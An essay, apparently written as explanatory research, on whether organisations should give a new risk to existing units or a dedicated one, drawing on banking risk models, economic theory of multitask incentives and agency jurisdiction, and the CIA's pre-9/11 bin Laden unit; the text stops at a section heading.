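# Adding a New Risk to Existing Units or Creating a Dedicated One: Evidence from Agencies and Firms, and Its Use for AI Safety

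## What is the choice between an existing unit and a new one?

When an organisation meets a hazard it has not handled before, its leaders have to decide who will deal with it. They can add the work to existing units' duties, set up a new unit for that hazard alone, or mix the two. Governments faced this choice over terrorism, banks over computer crime, and AI companies now face it over the dangers of their own models. The choice largely determines whether the people with time to look for a problem also know enough to recognise it, and whether they can do anything about it in the week before a launch.

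### The tasks inside a risk function

A risk function is the set of tasks by which an organisation finds, reduces, monitors and decides about one kind of harm. It need not be a department. Take an invented bank that has never had to worry about computer intrusion and is about to launch its first payments app. Its risk function for intrusion comes to roughly six tasks:

- research on the hazard: learning how intruders get into systems like the bank's and what they want there
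- building safeguards: writing the login checks and encrypting the customer records
- testing: attacking the app before criminals do
- deciding whether to proceed: weighing what the testers found against the cost of delay
- monitoring: watching for strange logins once customers are using the app
- responding to incidents: shutting an intruder out, telling customers, repairing the hole

Professional guidance divides the work in a similar way. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026, describes enterprise risk management as a coordinated set of activities rather than a single function: identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risks. The list has no separate entries for building a safeguard or deciding whether to launch. Both presumably fall under "managing", though there are good reasons to give those two jobs to different people.

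### Four arrangements

Integration means giving the risk function to line units (the units that make the product or deliver the main service) or to other existing units, alongside their present duties. A dedicated unit is a team or department whose main duty is managing the new risk. Hub and spoke is a compromise in which a small central unit sets standards and specialists work inside the line units. A separate agency moves much of the function out of the organisation to a body with its own head and budget, and usually its own legal powers.

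Stop authority and reporting lines also matter when comparing an existing unit with a new one. Stop authority is the formal right to delay or block a launch, release or project. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a unit's tasks, budget, pay and promotions.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who holds stop authority | Who controls budget and promotion | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
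| Integration | Staff of existing units, alongside other duties | Usually the head of the line unit | The same head | The line unit, and top management if the unit tells them |
| Dedicated unit | Specialists in the risk | Varies: the unit's head, or the chief executive on the unit's advice | The unit's head, within a budget from top management | The unit, so far as line units share what they know |
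| Hub and spoke | Specialists inside line units, working to central standards | Varies: the hub, the line head or both | Varies: the hub, the line head or both | Line unit and hub, if the specialists report to both |
| Separate agency | Agency staff inspect and test; the organisation still builds the safeguards | The agency, where the law gives it that power | The agency's head and whoever funds the agency | The agency, so far as organisations must disclose; it can compare many of them |

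The entries marked "varies" deserve the most attention, because readers can't tell from the name "dedicated unit" how much power its head has. Two companies can both announce such a unit when the head of one can block a product and the head of the other can only write a memo.

### The bank and the faulty password page

Suppose that three weeks before the launch, the payments app has a flaw that lets anyone who knows a customer's date of birth reset that customer's password.

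Under integration, the programmers on the payments team are best placed to notice a flaw in the page, since they wrote it and could repair it in an afternoon. But they may not look, because their manager judges them on the launch date and security is an extra. Economists have formal models of how people divide effort between a duty that pays and one that doesn't. Only the head of payments can delay the launch, and her bonus depends on it. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports the same complaint about real financial firms, where critics say the three lines of defence reward business staff for taking risk but not for managing it. After a theft, the head of payments should take the blame, but she will point out, with some justification, that the IT department ran the server and that the mortgage team had copied the same page.

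Now suppose the bank has a security department of a dozen people. Its testers spend all day looking for such flaws, so they have a good chance of finding this one and the mortgage team's copy of it. But they depend on the payments team to send them the app in time, and they know the code less well than the people who wrote it. If the chief executive has given the security chief authority to stop a launch, the launch is delayed. If not, the security chief has to argue with the head of payments in front of the chief executive, who has already promised the board a date. When money goes missing, the security chief will be blamed, perhaps even if he asked for a delay and was refused.

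With a hub and spoke, a security engineer sits among the payments programmers and applies the hub's rule on password resets. She is probably the most likely person to catch the flaw early, because she has both the training and the access. If she reports to the head of payments, who sets her pay, she has a reason not to pursue it, but if the hub sets her pay, her colleagues may stop inviting her to meetings. It is also unclear who is to blame under this arrangement. FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, warns in *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that similar arrangements, in which control staff sit partly in the business and partly in oversight, can dilute or fragment responsibility and duplicate work.

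A separate agency, such as a state supervisor of banks' computer systems, is the least likely to find this flaw before the launch, because its inspectors visit only once a year. But the inspectors may know that thieves used the same trick on three other banks last spring, which nobody inside the bank could know. If the law lets the agency forbid a launch, the bank's chief executive cannot overrule it, and no arrangement inside the bank gives that much protection. Afterwards the public blames the agency as well as the bank, and the bank's managers say they passed their inspection.

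Real financial firms have not settled the question this invented firm faces. *The three lines of defence* describes as a standing puzzle where to put information security, cyber crime, and risk specialists who sit with a business line. Similarly, the risk commentator Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that information security staff both run controls and advise on them, so they belong on both sides of any division between doing the work and overseeing it.

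### Difference and coordination

The classic research on why organisations divide up work, and the problems this causes, comes from two Harvard scholars, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch. In a 1967 article, they compared six industrial organisations using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. They looked at each company's sales, production and research units, according to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations. Each unit deals with a different part of the outside world: sales with the market, production with technical and economic conditions, and research with science.

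Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" for how much such units come to differ in their goals and habits of thought as well as their tasks, and "integration" for how well the units nonetheless work together. Differentiation makes integration harder, since people who think differently find it harder to agree. The most economically successful of the six firms managed both. *Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967), a book published the same year, extended the work with cases from the American chemical, food and packaging industries.

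For the bank, this idea means that security testers should think differently from payments staff. A tester who is as eager as the sales team to meet the launch date is not much use. But the difference helps only if the two groups then settle their disagreements and fix the page. Creating a separate unit secures the difference in thinking but makes those two steps harder.

In the four arrangements above, "integration" means having no distinct unit, but Lawrence and Lorsch use the word to mean cooperation between distinct units. *A Model of Organizational Integration, Implementation Effort, and Performance*, a paper in *Organization Science*, argues that the literature defines the concept poorly and proposes defining it as the extent to which distinct and interdependent parts make up a unified whole. By that definition, a bank with a dedicated security department could be highly integrated.

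The 1967 study offers a good way to describe the choice of where to put a new risk, but little direct evidence about which option is better. It covered only six firms, measured success by economic performance, and compared sales, production and research units, with no safety or risk office among them. The study became central to contingency theory, which holds that no single structure is best and that the right one depends on circumstances. People also cite it more than they read it. Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, counted 14,019 citations of the book on Google Scholar and argued that such citations tend to pass on one limited idea from a much richer study.

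### The three lines model

Companies most often divide risk duties using a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which published it in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense, dropped "of Defense" in 2020, and revised it again in July 2026. The first line is management, which delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line is staff who provide expertise and support, and who monitor and challenge the first line on risk. The third line is internal audit, whose employees check whether the whole system works and answer to the board so that management cannot steer their findings. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, also describes the second line as setting standards and the third as assessing the other two from outside.

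In its 2020 text, the IIA states explicitly that the three lines are roles and not parts of the structure, so a firm need not build three departments. Management may blend or separate the first two lines, and a single team or even a single person may hold both. So a bank that leaves security with its payments programmers and a bank with a large security department can both follow the model. Some firms add a further line. Unilever, according to ICAEW, has local audit teams as its third line and a corporate audit department as its fourth.

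Marks doubts the whole model because of this looseness. After the 2026 revision, he could find no decision by a board or a senior manager that the model would change. He seems right about the second line, whose definition now covers much of head office. He is less convincing about audit, where the model does limit who may do what. The 2020 text bars internal auditors from giving assurance on any activity that they run or have recently run, so a board that wants an independent opinion on that activity has to hire an outsider. If a bank asked its auditors to build the new login checks, it could not then rely on them to judge those checks.

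The authority to stop an activity was decisive in the bank's case, but the model does not give it to the second line, whose duties are to advise, test, monitor, report and challenge. According to the 2020 text, second-line staff are also never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line.

### Different tasks, different homes

Once the function is divided into parts, the choice between separating and integrating can be made for each part. Banking regulators already treat it that way. The Central Bank of the UAE makes business managers responsible for identifying and controlling risks, and gives risk management, compliance and audit their own duties. Under a narrower 2012 rule in the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* requirements, staff who monitor and enforce risk policy should have authority independent of the units they oversee. That rule doesn't prevent a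 bank from having those units build the safeguards.

The invented bank might sensibly divide the work as follows. The payments programmers should build the safeguards, because a login check that someone else adds afterwards tends to be worse. Testing should go to people who did not write the code and whose pay does not depend on the launch date. A central team helps with monitoring, since three odd logins in three departments seem insignificant until someone compares them. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) gives this as the reason why second-line specialists support the business but stay separate enough to spot patterns and emerging risks. Research on intruders' methods can go almost anywhere that protects the researchers' time. The programmers and the central team should handle incidents together. The launch decision is the hardest to assign,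 because whoever makes it has to weigh a certain loss now against an uncertain one later, and a manager who bears only one of the two will probably get it wrong.

Moving too much work to the specialists also causes problems. *The Three Lines Model*, an article on the trade site banking.vision, describes a case in which second-line staff had gradually taken over day-to-day controls on data quality. The business departments came to rely on the second line's approvals and no longer felt fully responsible for their own data. To fix this, the departments took back data collection and the initial controls, compliance staff kept the standards and the spot checks, and internal audit later examined the whole system. This is a single case, and it concerns data rather than intruders, but the bank's programmers could easily come to rely on the specialists in the same way and feel less responsible for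 security.

Splitting tasks between units can also cause information to get lost between them. The IIA's newsletter for boards, *Tone at the Top* (August 2026), warns that risks that cut across the enterprise become harder to detect when each function keeps its findings to itself. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not started to join up their assurance work or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature effort.

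### Why success is hard to judge

That survey counts arrangements rather than break-ins or losses, and much of what people know about risk units has the same limitation. The main reason is that disasters are too rare for one organisation's record to show much about whether its unit works. Suppose that a disaster strikes an unprotected organisation with a probability of 5% a year, and that a good unit cuts this to 2.5%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 60% without the unit ($0.95^{10}$) and about 78% with it ($0.975^{10}$), so that outcome is only 1.3 times as likely if the unit works as if it does nothing. An organisation would need nearly 90 years without a disaster for its record to favour the unit by ten to one, and the hazard would have to stay the same throughout, which no new hazard does.

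Pooling many organisations provides more years of data sooner, but differences between the organisations can distort the results. Leaders often create a unit just after a disaster. If the disaster was partly bad luck, the next few years would probably have gone better anyway, but the new unit gets the credit. Comparing organisations with and without a unit can instead make units look less effective than they are, because organisations with the most dangerous work have the most reason to set one up. A new monitoring team also finds incidents that nobody used to record, so the count may rise in the same year that the organisation becomes safer.

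A unit's survival is also weak evidence that it works. A board may keep a security department because regulators expect one, or because closing it would look terrible after the next theft, while the programmers carry on as before. Organisation scholars use the term decoupling for a formal structure that doesn't affect daily work. Closure doesn't prove failure either, since managers sometimes dissolve a unit because its methods have become routine in the line units. Better evidence includes how long a known flaw stayed open, whether the testers saw the app before the launch date was set, and how often an objection changed a launch date. Outsiders rarely see this evidence until an inquiry publishes it, usually after something has gone wrong.

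## Why might a new duty lose out in an existing unit, and what does separating it cost?

The invented bank's head of payments neglected security because her bonus depended on the launch date, but she need not have been careless or dishonest. Economists have shown that even a conscientious worker with a sensible employer will put less effort into a duty nobody can measure once the employer pays for performance on another. This is the main theoretical case for giving a new risk to a separate unit. The case against is less tidy and mostly concerns what people in a separate unit won't know and what everyone else will stop doing once it exists.

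### A worker with two duties

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' scores in basic skills, teachers will spend more time on them and less on creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Critics of such schemes wanted a fixed salary. Economic models of the time could not easily explain why the critics might be right, because they treated a job as a single task.

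Take a programmer on the bank's payments team. Task 1 is safety, which the bank cannot measure. Task 2 is output, which it can measure with some error. (Holmstrom and Milgrom number the two tasks the other way round.) The bank pays a salary plus a reward $a_2$ for each unit of measured output. It can't pay a reward for safety, because it has no measure to attach one to. The best value of $a_2$ depends on the following:

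- $B_1$ and $B_2$: what one more unit of effort on safety, or on output, is worth to the bank
- $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$: how quickly each kind of effort becomes more burdensome as the programmer does more of it
- $C_{12}$: how much a unit of effort on one task adds to the burden of a further unit on the other (positive if the tasks compete for the same attention, negative if one makes the other easier)
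- $r$: how much the programmer dislikes risk
- $s^2$: the variance of the output measure, meaning how much luck gets into it

The programmer adds output effort until the burden of the last unit equals $a_2$. He adds safety effort until the burden of the last unit is zero, because he gets nothing extra for it and does only as much as he is happy to do anyway. Now raise the reward a little. Each extra unit of output effort makes safety work more burdensome by $C_{12}$, so he cuts safety by $C_{12}/C_{11}$ units to bring its burden back to zero. What the bank gains from that unit of output effort is therefore $B_2 - B_1C_{12}/C_{11}$, the value of the output less the value of the safety work it displaced. Against this the bank has to set the programmer's burden and a cost of risk, since someone whose pay depends partly on luck wants a higher average wage to make up for it. That cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}rs^2a_2^2$.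 Balancing the gain from a slightly higher reward against these costs gives

$$a_2 = \frac{B_2 - B_1\,C_{12}/C_{11}}{1 + r s^2\,(C_{22} - C_{12}^2/C_{11})}$$

Suppose that both tasks are worth the same to the bank ($B_1 = B_2 = 1$), that $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$, that the tasks compete moderately ($C_{12} = 0.5$), and that $rs^2 = 1$. Suppose also that the programmer would put one unit of effort into each task without any reward. The best reward is then $0.5/1.75$, or about 0.29. With that reward, effort on output rises from 1 to about 1.38, and effort on safety falls from 1 to about 0.81.

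This result assumes that the bank sets the best possible reward, knowing that the bonus reduces safety somewhat. If the job involved only output, the best reward would be 0.5. A bank that ignored the safety duty and paid 0.5 would push safety effort down to about 0.67. If safety were worth twice as much as output ($B_1 = 2$), the best reward would be zero, so the bank should pay a flat salary even though it has a usable measure of output.

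The result depends on the sign of $C_{12}$, which is negative if the two tasks help each other. For example, a programmer who understands the login code well enough to extend it quickly may also see its security holes. If $C_{12}$ is $-0.5$ and everything else is unchanged, the best reward is about 0.86 and safety effort rises to about 1.57, so no separate unit is needed. Much of the argument about where to put a new risk therefore depends on whether work on it competes with the unit's main work, and people who have never done either job will find that hard to judge.

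### Dividing the job

If one programmer handles safety and another handles output, and each still puts one unit of effort into their task without extra pay, the best reward for output rises to 0.5 because the output programmer has no safety work to neglect. Output effort is then 1.5 and safety effort returns to 1, both higher than in the combined job.

This comparison unfairly favours separation, because the bank employs a second person only when it separates the jobs. A fairer comparison has two programmers in both cases. In their analysis of job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how tiring another hour of work is depends only on the total hours already worked, whatever the task. Suppose each programmer is willing to work 2 units on a flat salary. If both do both jobs, the bank cannot offer a bonus for output, because even the smallest would lead them to put all their effort into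 output. The bank gets 2 units of safety and 2 of output in total. If they specialise, the safety programmer still works 2 units on a flat salary, and the output programmer works 2.5 at a reward of 0.5.

In this version, the gain from separation is all extra output, because a bank that was holding down its bonuses to protect safety can stop doing so. A bank that had never held them down would gain safety instead. Organisations that have just met a new hazard are probably more like the second bank, because they set their bonuses before the hazard appeared.

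Holmstrom and Milgrom prove three results about how to group many small tasks into two jobs. Only one person should be responsible for each task. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, even if the two workers start out identical. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and a lighter load. Many firms treat research staff this way, and the third result would fit a safety team too, though a chief executive may mistake the team's modest bonuses and shorter hours for a lack of effort.

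The paper also describes two remedies that keep the duty in the existing unit, though both reduce output. An employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it, so the bank could leave security with the payments team and stop paying bonuses for launch dates. The bank could also restrict what the team may do, for example by banning any launch until someone has run the standard tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a reasonable response to work that nobody can measure well.

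Some evidence supports the general theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to research by Anderson and Schmittlein on firms that sold electronic components, some through their own salespeople and some through independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was managers' difficulty measuring an individual's sales. This supports the idea that employers avoid strong incentives where measurement is poor, but it doesn't test whether a separate safety unit makes anything safer.

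Holmstrom and Milgrom call their analysis of job design a first pass and list several limitations. It assumes the employer can divide work freely, but the same person often determines both quality and quantity. For example, whoever writes a password page also decides how safe it is. The analysis also assumes that luck in one task is unrelated to luck in another, that no tasks help each other, and that people never rotate between jobs. A further limitation, more important for risk work, is that the safety worker in the model needs nothing from the output worker, while real testers need the code, an explanation of it, and someone willing to fix what they find.

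### Agencies and their secondary goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that the model also applies to government, even though civil servants seldom get bonuses. Congress rewards and punishes agencies through budgets, hearings and changes to what they are allowed to do, based on what it can see. Agencies will therefore do too little on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with easily measured ones. His main case is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife. Critics have long accused it of putting timber first. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are scarce and often secretive.

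Biber argues that the distortion can arise even when agency staff care about wildlife as much as Congress does, because Congress can't be sure that they do and so judges them on results it can measure. If that is right, appointing a forest supervisor who loves owls won't solve the problem, and a bank can't fully solve its own by choosing a payments chief who worries about security.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a different explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989). According to Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, Wilson set out to explain why even agencies that want to grow often turn down new work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation resisted taking on narcotics, the US Navy neglected sealift (carrying the army's troops and equipment by ship), and the Air Force neglected airlift. All three tasks were close to what the agencies already did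 and would have brought in money. Wilson argued that such tasks threaten an agency's sense of mission and bring extra costs and new ways to fail.

Ting objects that if cost is the obstacle, the legislature could simply pay more, and that one can't know whether an agency will fear failure without knowing what happens to it when it fails. He also thinks "sense of mission" has the same weakness as explanations based on technical similarity, since an outsider can rarely tell in advance which tasks will fit. This seems fair. Carrying soldiers by ship looks like naval work, and saying afterwards that it lay outside the Navy's mission mostly restates that the Navy neglected it. But Wilson's account, unlike the pay models, includes the fact that people join an organisation to do a certain kind of work and look up to the colleagues who do it best. A cargo pilot may be paid the same as a fighter pilot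 but still work in an Air Force run by fighter pilots.

Careers link the two explanations. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) studies officials who work to build a reputation rather than to earn a bonus. In the model, pursuing several missions weakens an official's incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing, because a good year is weaker evidence of her ability if nobody knows what she was trying to do. The paper also finds that specialising raises incentives and professionalisation creates a sense of mission. On this view, a dedicated unit helps even if pay stays the same, because a security tester in a security department can become known as a good security tester.

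Biber is cautious about splitting agencies because many goals are too entangled to divide. One agency can't manage the trees in a forest while another manages the owls that live in them, for example. He describes two ways a second agency can check the first without taking over its work. In the weaker version, which he takes from the legal scholars DeShazo and Freeman, the second agency comments on the first agency's plans and tries to persuade it to change them. In the stronger version, it can block the plans, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can in effect do when a federal project would drive a protected species to extinction. Blocking is more likely to secure a minimum of attention to the neglected goal, but it leads to lawsuits and delay, or takes up the time of the politicians who have to enforce it.

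Lee (2019) points out that a legislature has only two ways to give every agency one core mission. Either the agency ranks its duties and concentrates on the top one, which encourages it to neglect the rest, or Congress assigns each new problem to another agency, new or existing, as it arises. Lee argues that both approaches place significant burdens on government and society.

### Authority without information

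Many of the costs of a separate unit come from what its staff don't know. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who has the right to decide but doesn't know enough to use it will usually approve whatever her better-informed subordinates propose.

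Suppose the bank's security chief can stop any change to the payments app. The payments team makes 100 changes a year, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. She has enough staff to examine 20 changes properly. She can't refuse the other 80 without shutting down the app, so she approves them on the payments team's word. In practice the team controls those 80 changes, even though she has formal authority over all 100. If she can't tell in advance which changes are flawed, she will catch about two of the ten.

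Suppose instead that the chief has no right to stop anything, but one of her engineers works among the programmers. The engineer notices nine of the ten flaws and persuades the head of payments to fix half of those. Four or five flaws get fixed, about twice as many as the chief caught with full stop authority. These numbers are invented, and the chief would do better with stop authority if the head of payments ignored the engineer nine times out of ten. Stop authority and access multiply each other, so a unit with a lot of one and almost none of the other won't achieve much.

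Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority towards subordinates, including an overloaded superior and urgent decisions. Both tend to apply in the week before a launch, so a risk unit's real authority may be lowest just when its formal authority matters most. Nobody can therefore judge such a unit by reading its charter. A unit that has never blocked anything might have had no objections, known too little to object, or been too busy.

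They also find that giving subordinates more real authority encourages them to show initiative, but the superior loses some control. When a central unit takes over, it gains control but subordinates have less reason to show initiative. Suppose the bank's central testers have a 20% chance of finding any given flaw, and the programmers independently have a 50% chance. The chance that someone finds it is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%. The bank then triples its central staff, whose chance rises to 60%. If the programmers carry on as before, the combined chance becomes 80%. But if they look less carefully because they are relying on the testers, and their own chance drops to 20%, the combined chance is only 68%. If they stop looking altogether, it is 60%, the same as at the start, although the bank now pays three times as many testers.

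This is the cost people mean when they say that a safety department makes safety someone else's job. A programmer with ten things to do will sensibly drop the one that a whole department does full-time. The same thing seems to have happened in the banking.vision case, where business departments came to rely on their compliance staff for data quality. We can't tell from the models how large this effect usually is, and the arithmetic above depends entirely on it.

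### Duplication and offices for show

Two units that look for the same flaws duplicate some work, but the duplication can be useful. Ting mentions a line of research going back to Martin Landau in 1969 that treats it as insurance against random failure in any one agency. If two teams each miss one flaw in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If they took the same courses and run the same scanning tool, the second team may well miss the same flaws and add little. Duplication is worthwhile when the second team thinks differently from the first, as Lawrence and Lorsch's work on differentiation would also suggest.

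Rivalry can make things worse by discouraging units from sharing their work. In *Turf Wars*, Herrera, Reuben and Ting analyze a game, and test it in an experiment, in which one player decides whether to share a project with others. Sharing can increase the group's output, but players with a share are rewarded according to who did best, so sharing also creates competitors. For example, a payments team that shows its app to the security department early will get a safer app, but someone in security can then take credit for finding the flaw. The team can avoid this by showing the app late, and it would be hard to disprove a claim that the app wasn't ready sooner.

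An organisation may also create a unit without wanting it to change anything. In their classic 1977 account of this kind of decoupling, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices and procedures because regulators, professions and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. Following those procedures strictly would often get in the way of the work, so managers keep them separate from it by leaving the office's goals vague, avoiding close inspection of results, and trusting that everyone is acting in good faith. The organisation gains legitimacy while its work continues much as before.

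The people who set up and staff a decoupled safety office may sincerely believe in it. Integration can be just as empty. For example, a bank can add "security" to every programmer's job description and change nothing. But a new department with a named head is easier to show to a regulator than a line in a job description, so outside pressure probably produces too many departments. Outsiders have some reason to be suspicious when a bank creates one in the month after a theft, before anyone has worked out what it will do.

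### When does combining the duties win?

In Ting's model, whether an existing unit neglects a new duty depends on how the goals of its staff compare with those of the politicians they answer to. A legislature has two tasks to assign and can give both to one agency or one to each of two agencies. Each task succeeds or fails, and an agency that spends more raises the chance of success. The legislature can see the results but not how an agency spends its money. It can set budgets beforehand and hand out rewards afterwards.

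Ting finds that a legislature should separate two tasks if the agency cares about one of them at least as much as the legislature does. A combined agency would move money from the task it likes less to the task it likes more, and separate budgets prevent that. If the agency cares less than the legislature about both tasks, the legislature should combine them. It can then offer an especially large reward if both succeed, so that effort on one task makes effort on the other more worthwhile.

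A small example using Ting's formulas shows the gain from the second arrangement. Suppose each success is worth 1 to the legislature, achieving success with probability $p$ costs $p^2$, and the agencies have no interest of their own in either task. With two agencies, the legislature does best by paying each 1/3 for a success. Each then succeeds one time in six, and the legislature keeps about 0.17 after paying budgets and rewards. With one agency, it can pay 0.2 for a single success and 1.4 for two. Each task then succeeds one time in five, and the legislature keeps 0.20.

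Ting applies this to a long-running dispute in the American military over who should fly the aircraft that support soldiers on the ground. Reformers complain that it is wasteful for each of the four services to have what amounts to its own air force. But the Air Force prefers to bomb targets far behind the front, which suits larger and more expensive aircraft and carries less risk of hitting friendly troops. If it were also given the support job, it would probably shift resources away from that job. The Marines need that support to survive, and they train their pilots as infantry too. The example shows that there is a third option besides the obvious existing unit and a brand new one, which is to give the neglected task to the existing unit whose people suffer when nobody does it. A bank could similarly give payments security to the fraud department, which has to clean up after every theft.

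Ting's case for combining tasks is weaker for safety, because the legislature can reward success on both tasks only if it can see whether each has succeeded. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that nobody can see whether safety work has succeeded. That is much closer to the truth for rare disasters, since most years look like a success whatever anyone did. Ting also finds that when the legislature can't offer rewards at all, separating the tasks is never worse than combining them and is often better. Together, the two models support separation for rare, hard-to-measure harms, provided the units don't need much from each other.

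Much real work does not meet that proviso. Ting deliberately assumes that combining tasks brings no savings and that success on one has no effect on the other. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, drops this assumption. In its model, asking one agency to balance competing missions blurs its priorities and hurts its performance, but a single agency can still outperform two because the tasks may need coordination. The need for coordination is greatest when the blurring does the most harm, so a split does the most damage in the same cases where the argument for it is strongest. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that when agencies must both support and restrain the same people, their staff are less certain how their work connects to the agency's goals, and the agencies are less likely to meet those goals.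 It also warns that the usual remedies bring other problems, including neglected goals and failures of coordination.

### Predictions

The theories disagree less than they first seem to, since each assumes different conditions. They lead to seven predictions about what should happen when a real organisation moves a duty:

1. A new risk duty loses staff time and money in an existing unit when the unit's leaders earn rewards for output, nobody can measure the risk work, and the two compete for the same people. Moving the duty to a dedicated unit should then raise the effort that goes into it. If leaders' pay and promotion don't depend on output, the move should make much less difference.
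2. Integration does at least as well as separation when the skills and knowledge that produce the output also reduce the risk. The signs would be line staff who find most of the flaws themselves, and specialists who mostly confirm what the line staff already knew.
3. An existing unit looks after a new duty well if its own main work suffers when the harm occurs. Technical similarity between the old work and the new is a poorer guide.
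4. A dedicated unit that has stop authority but relies on line units for its information will rarely use that authority, and will use it least when time is short. A unit with good access and a chief executive who listens can change more decisions with no formal veto at all. Cases in which a well-informed unit without a veto lost every argument would count against this.
5. Separation does worst where people must build the safeguard into the product as they make it. The failures should look like late handovers, warnings that reached the wrong desk, and known flaws that neither unit thought it had to fix. Hub and spoke should do better here, as long as the line unit does not control the specialists' pay.
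6. After an organisation creates a dedicated unit, line staff do less risk work of their own unless their managers still answer for the harm. If they cut back far enough, the organisation ends up no safer than before and with a larger payroll.
7. A unit that leaders create mainly to satisfy outsiders changes the organisation chart but leaves launch dates, budgets and designs alone. It should also be easy to close, move or starve once outsiders lose interest, because nobody's daily work depends on it.

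## What happened when security agencies took on terrorism and pandemics?

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) created a unit for Osama bin Laden in 1996, about five years before his organisation, al-Qaeda, carried out the attacks of September 2001. An inquiry later published much of the internal record, which shows what the unit knew and who turned down its requests. Congress later took the opposite approach with the disaster agency, moving it into a department built around terrorism, and the White House did the same with its pandemic staff, merging them into a wider team.

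### The CIA's bin Laden unit

American intelligence had a dedicated unit for terrorism well before bin Laden became known. After attacks on the Rome and Athens airports in the mid-1980s, the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and loosely led the other intelligence agencies, created a Counterterrorist Center. It brought together people who ran spies, analysts who studied the spies' reports, and officials on loan from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies. The Center formally answered to the Director, but according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, most of its chiefs came from the clandestine service and in practice looked to the head of that service for guidance.

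The bin Laden unit, which had a dozen officers, began inside the Center as an experiment. David Cohen, the head of CIA operations, wanted to try a "virtual station", an office at headquarters that would work on a subject the way an overseas station works on a country. He had trouble finding any operations officer willing to run it, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*. He settled on a former analyst, who had noticed a stream of reports about bin Laden and suggested concentrating on him.

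The unit learned quickly. By 1997 its officers knew that bin Laden was more than a financier, that al-Qaeda had a military committee planning operations against American interests worldwide, and that it was trying to get nuclear material. That year the Counterterrorist Center, which the unit belonged to, was still calling bin Laden an "extremist financier". The intelligence agencies also updated their joint estimate of the terrorist danger in 1997, for the last time before the 9/11 attacks. The six-page update had three sentences about bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004).

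This is good evidence that a dedicated unit increases the attention a new risk gets. It is also evidence that a small unit's knowledge may not spread. The unit sent out many reports, but according to the 9/11 Commission's staff statement *Intelligence Policy*, few people elsewhere shared its alarm, and its employees felt that their peers ridiculed their zeal.

### Information without authority

By the autumn of 1997 the unit had a plan to capture bin Laden. Afghan tribesmen working with the CIA would raid his compound near Kandahar at night and hand him over for trial. The CIA held several full rehearsals. Its lead officer in the field put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40%, and the Center gave the attorney general an estimate of 30%.

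Senior managers disliked the plan because they expected deaths and worried that the operation would look like an assassination. James Pavitt, then the second-ranking official in the operations directorate, also calculated that it would cost several million dollars, which he did not want to take from his existing budget. In late May 1998 the chief of the Counterterrorist Center met the Director, George Tenet, Pavitt and a division head, and then told the bin Laden unit's chief to stand down. Participants later disagreed about who had made the decision, though Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he alone had. Ten weeks later al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa.

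Rejecting the plan wasn't obviously a mistake, since a raid with a 30% or 40% chance of success could have killed many people for nothing. But the episode shows how little the unit controlled. It knew more about bin Laden than anyone else in the government, but it couldn't commit the money or approve the operation, and its chief heard about the decisive meeting afterwards from his boss. The theory in the last section suggested that a well-informed unit can do without formal power if senior people listen. Tenet was giving bin Laden considerable personal attention, and the unit still lost the argument it cared about most.

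The effect on funding is harder to judge. The National Security Archive quotes a CIA document from April 2000 saying that budget constraints would move the bin Laden unit from an "offensive to defensive posture". However, the 9/11 Commission found that the Center's budget had escaped the cuts that hit much of the CIA in the 1990s. Tenet sought to rebuild the whole agency, reasoning that the Center depended on its other parts. That is a reasonable argument for integration, but his strategy meant that the most urgent work had to share any new money with the rest of the agency.

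Tenet tried to mobilise the existing agencies. In December 1998 he wrote in a memo, "We are at war," and asked that nobody spare people or resources. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else, because they were already doing all they could. Tenet didn't control the other agencies' budgets, so he could do little about it.

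### What the unit missed

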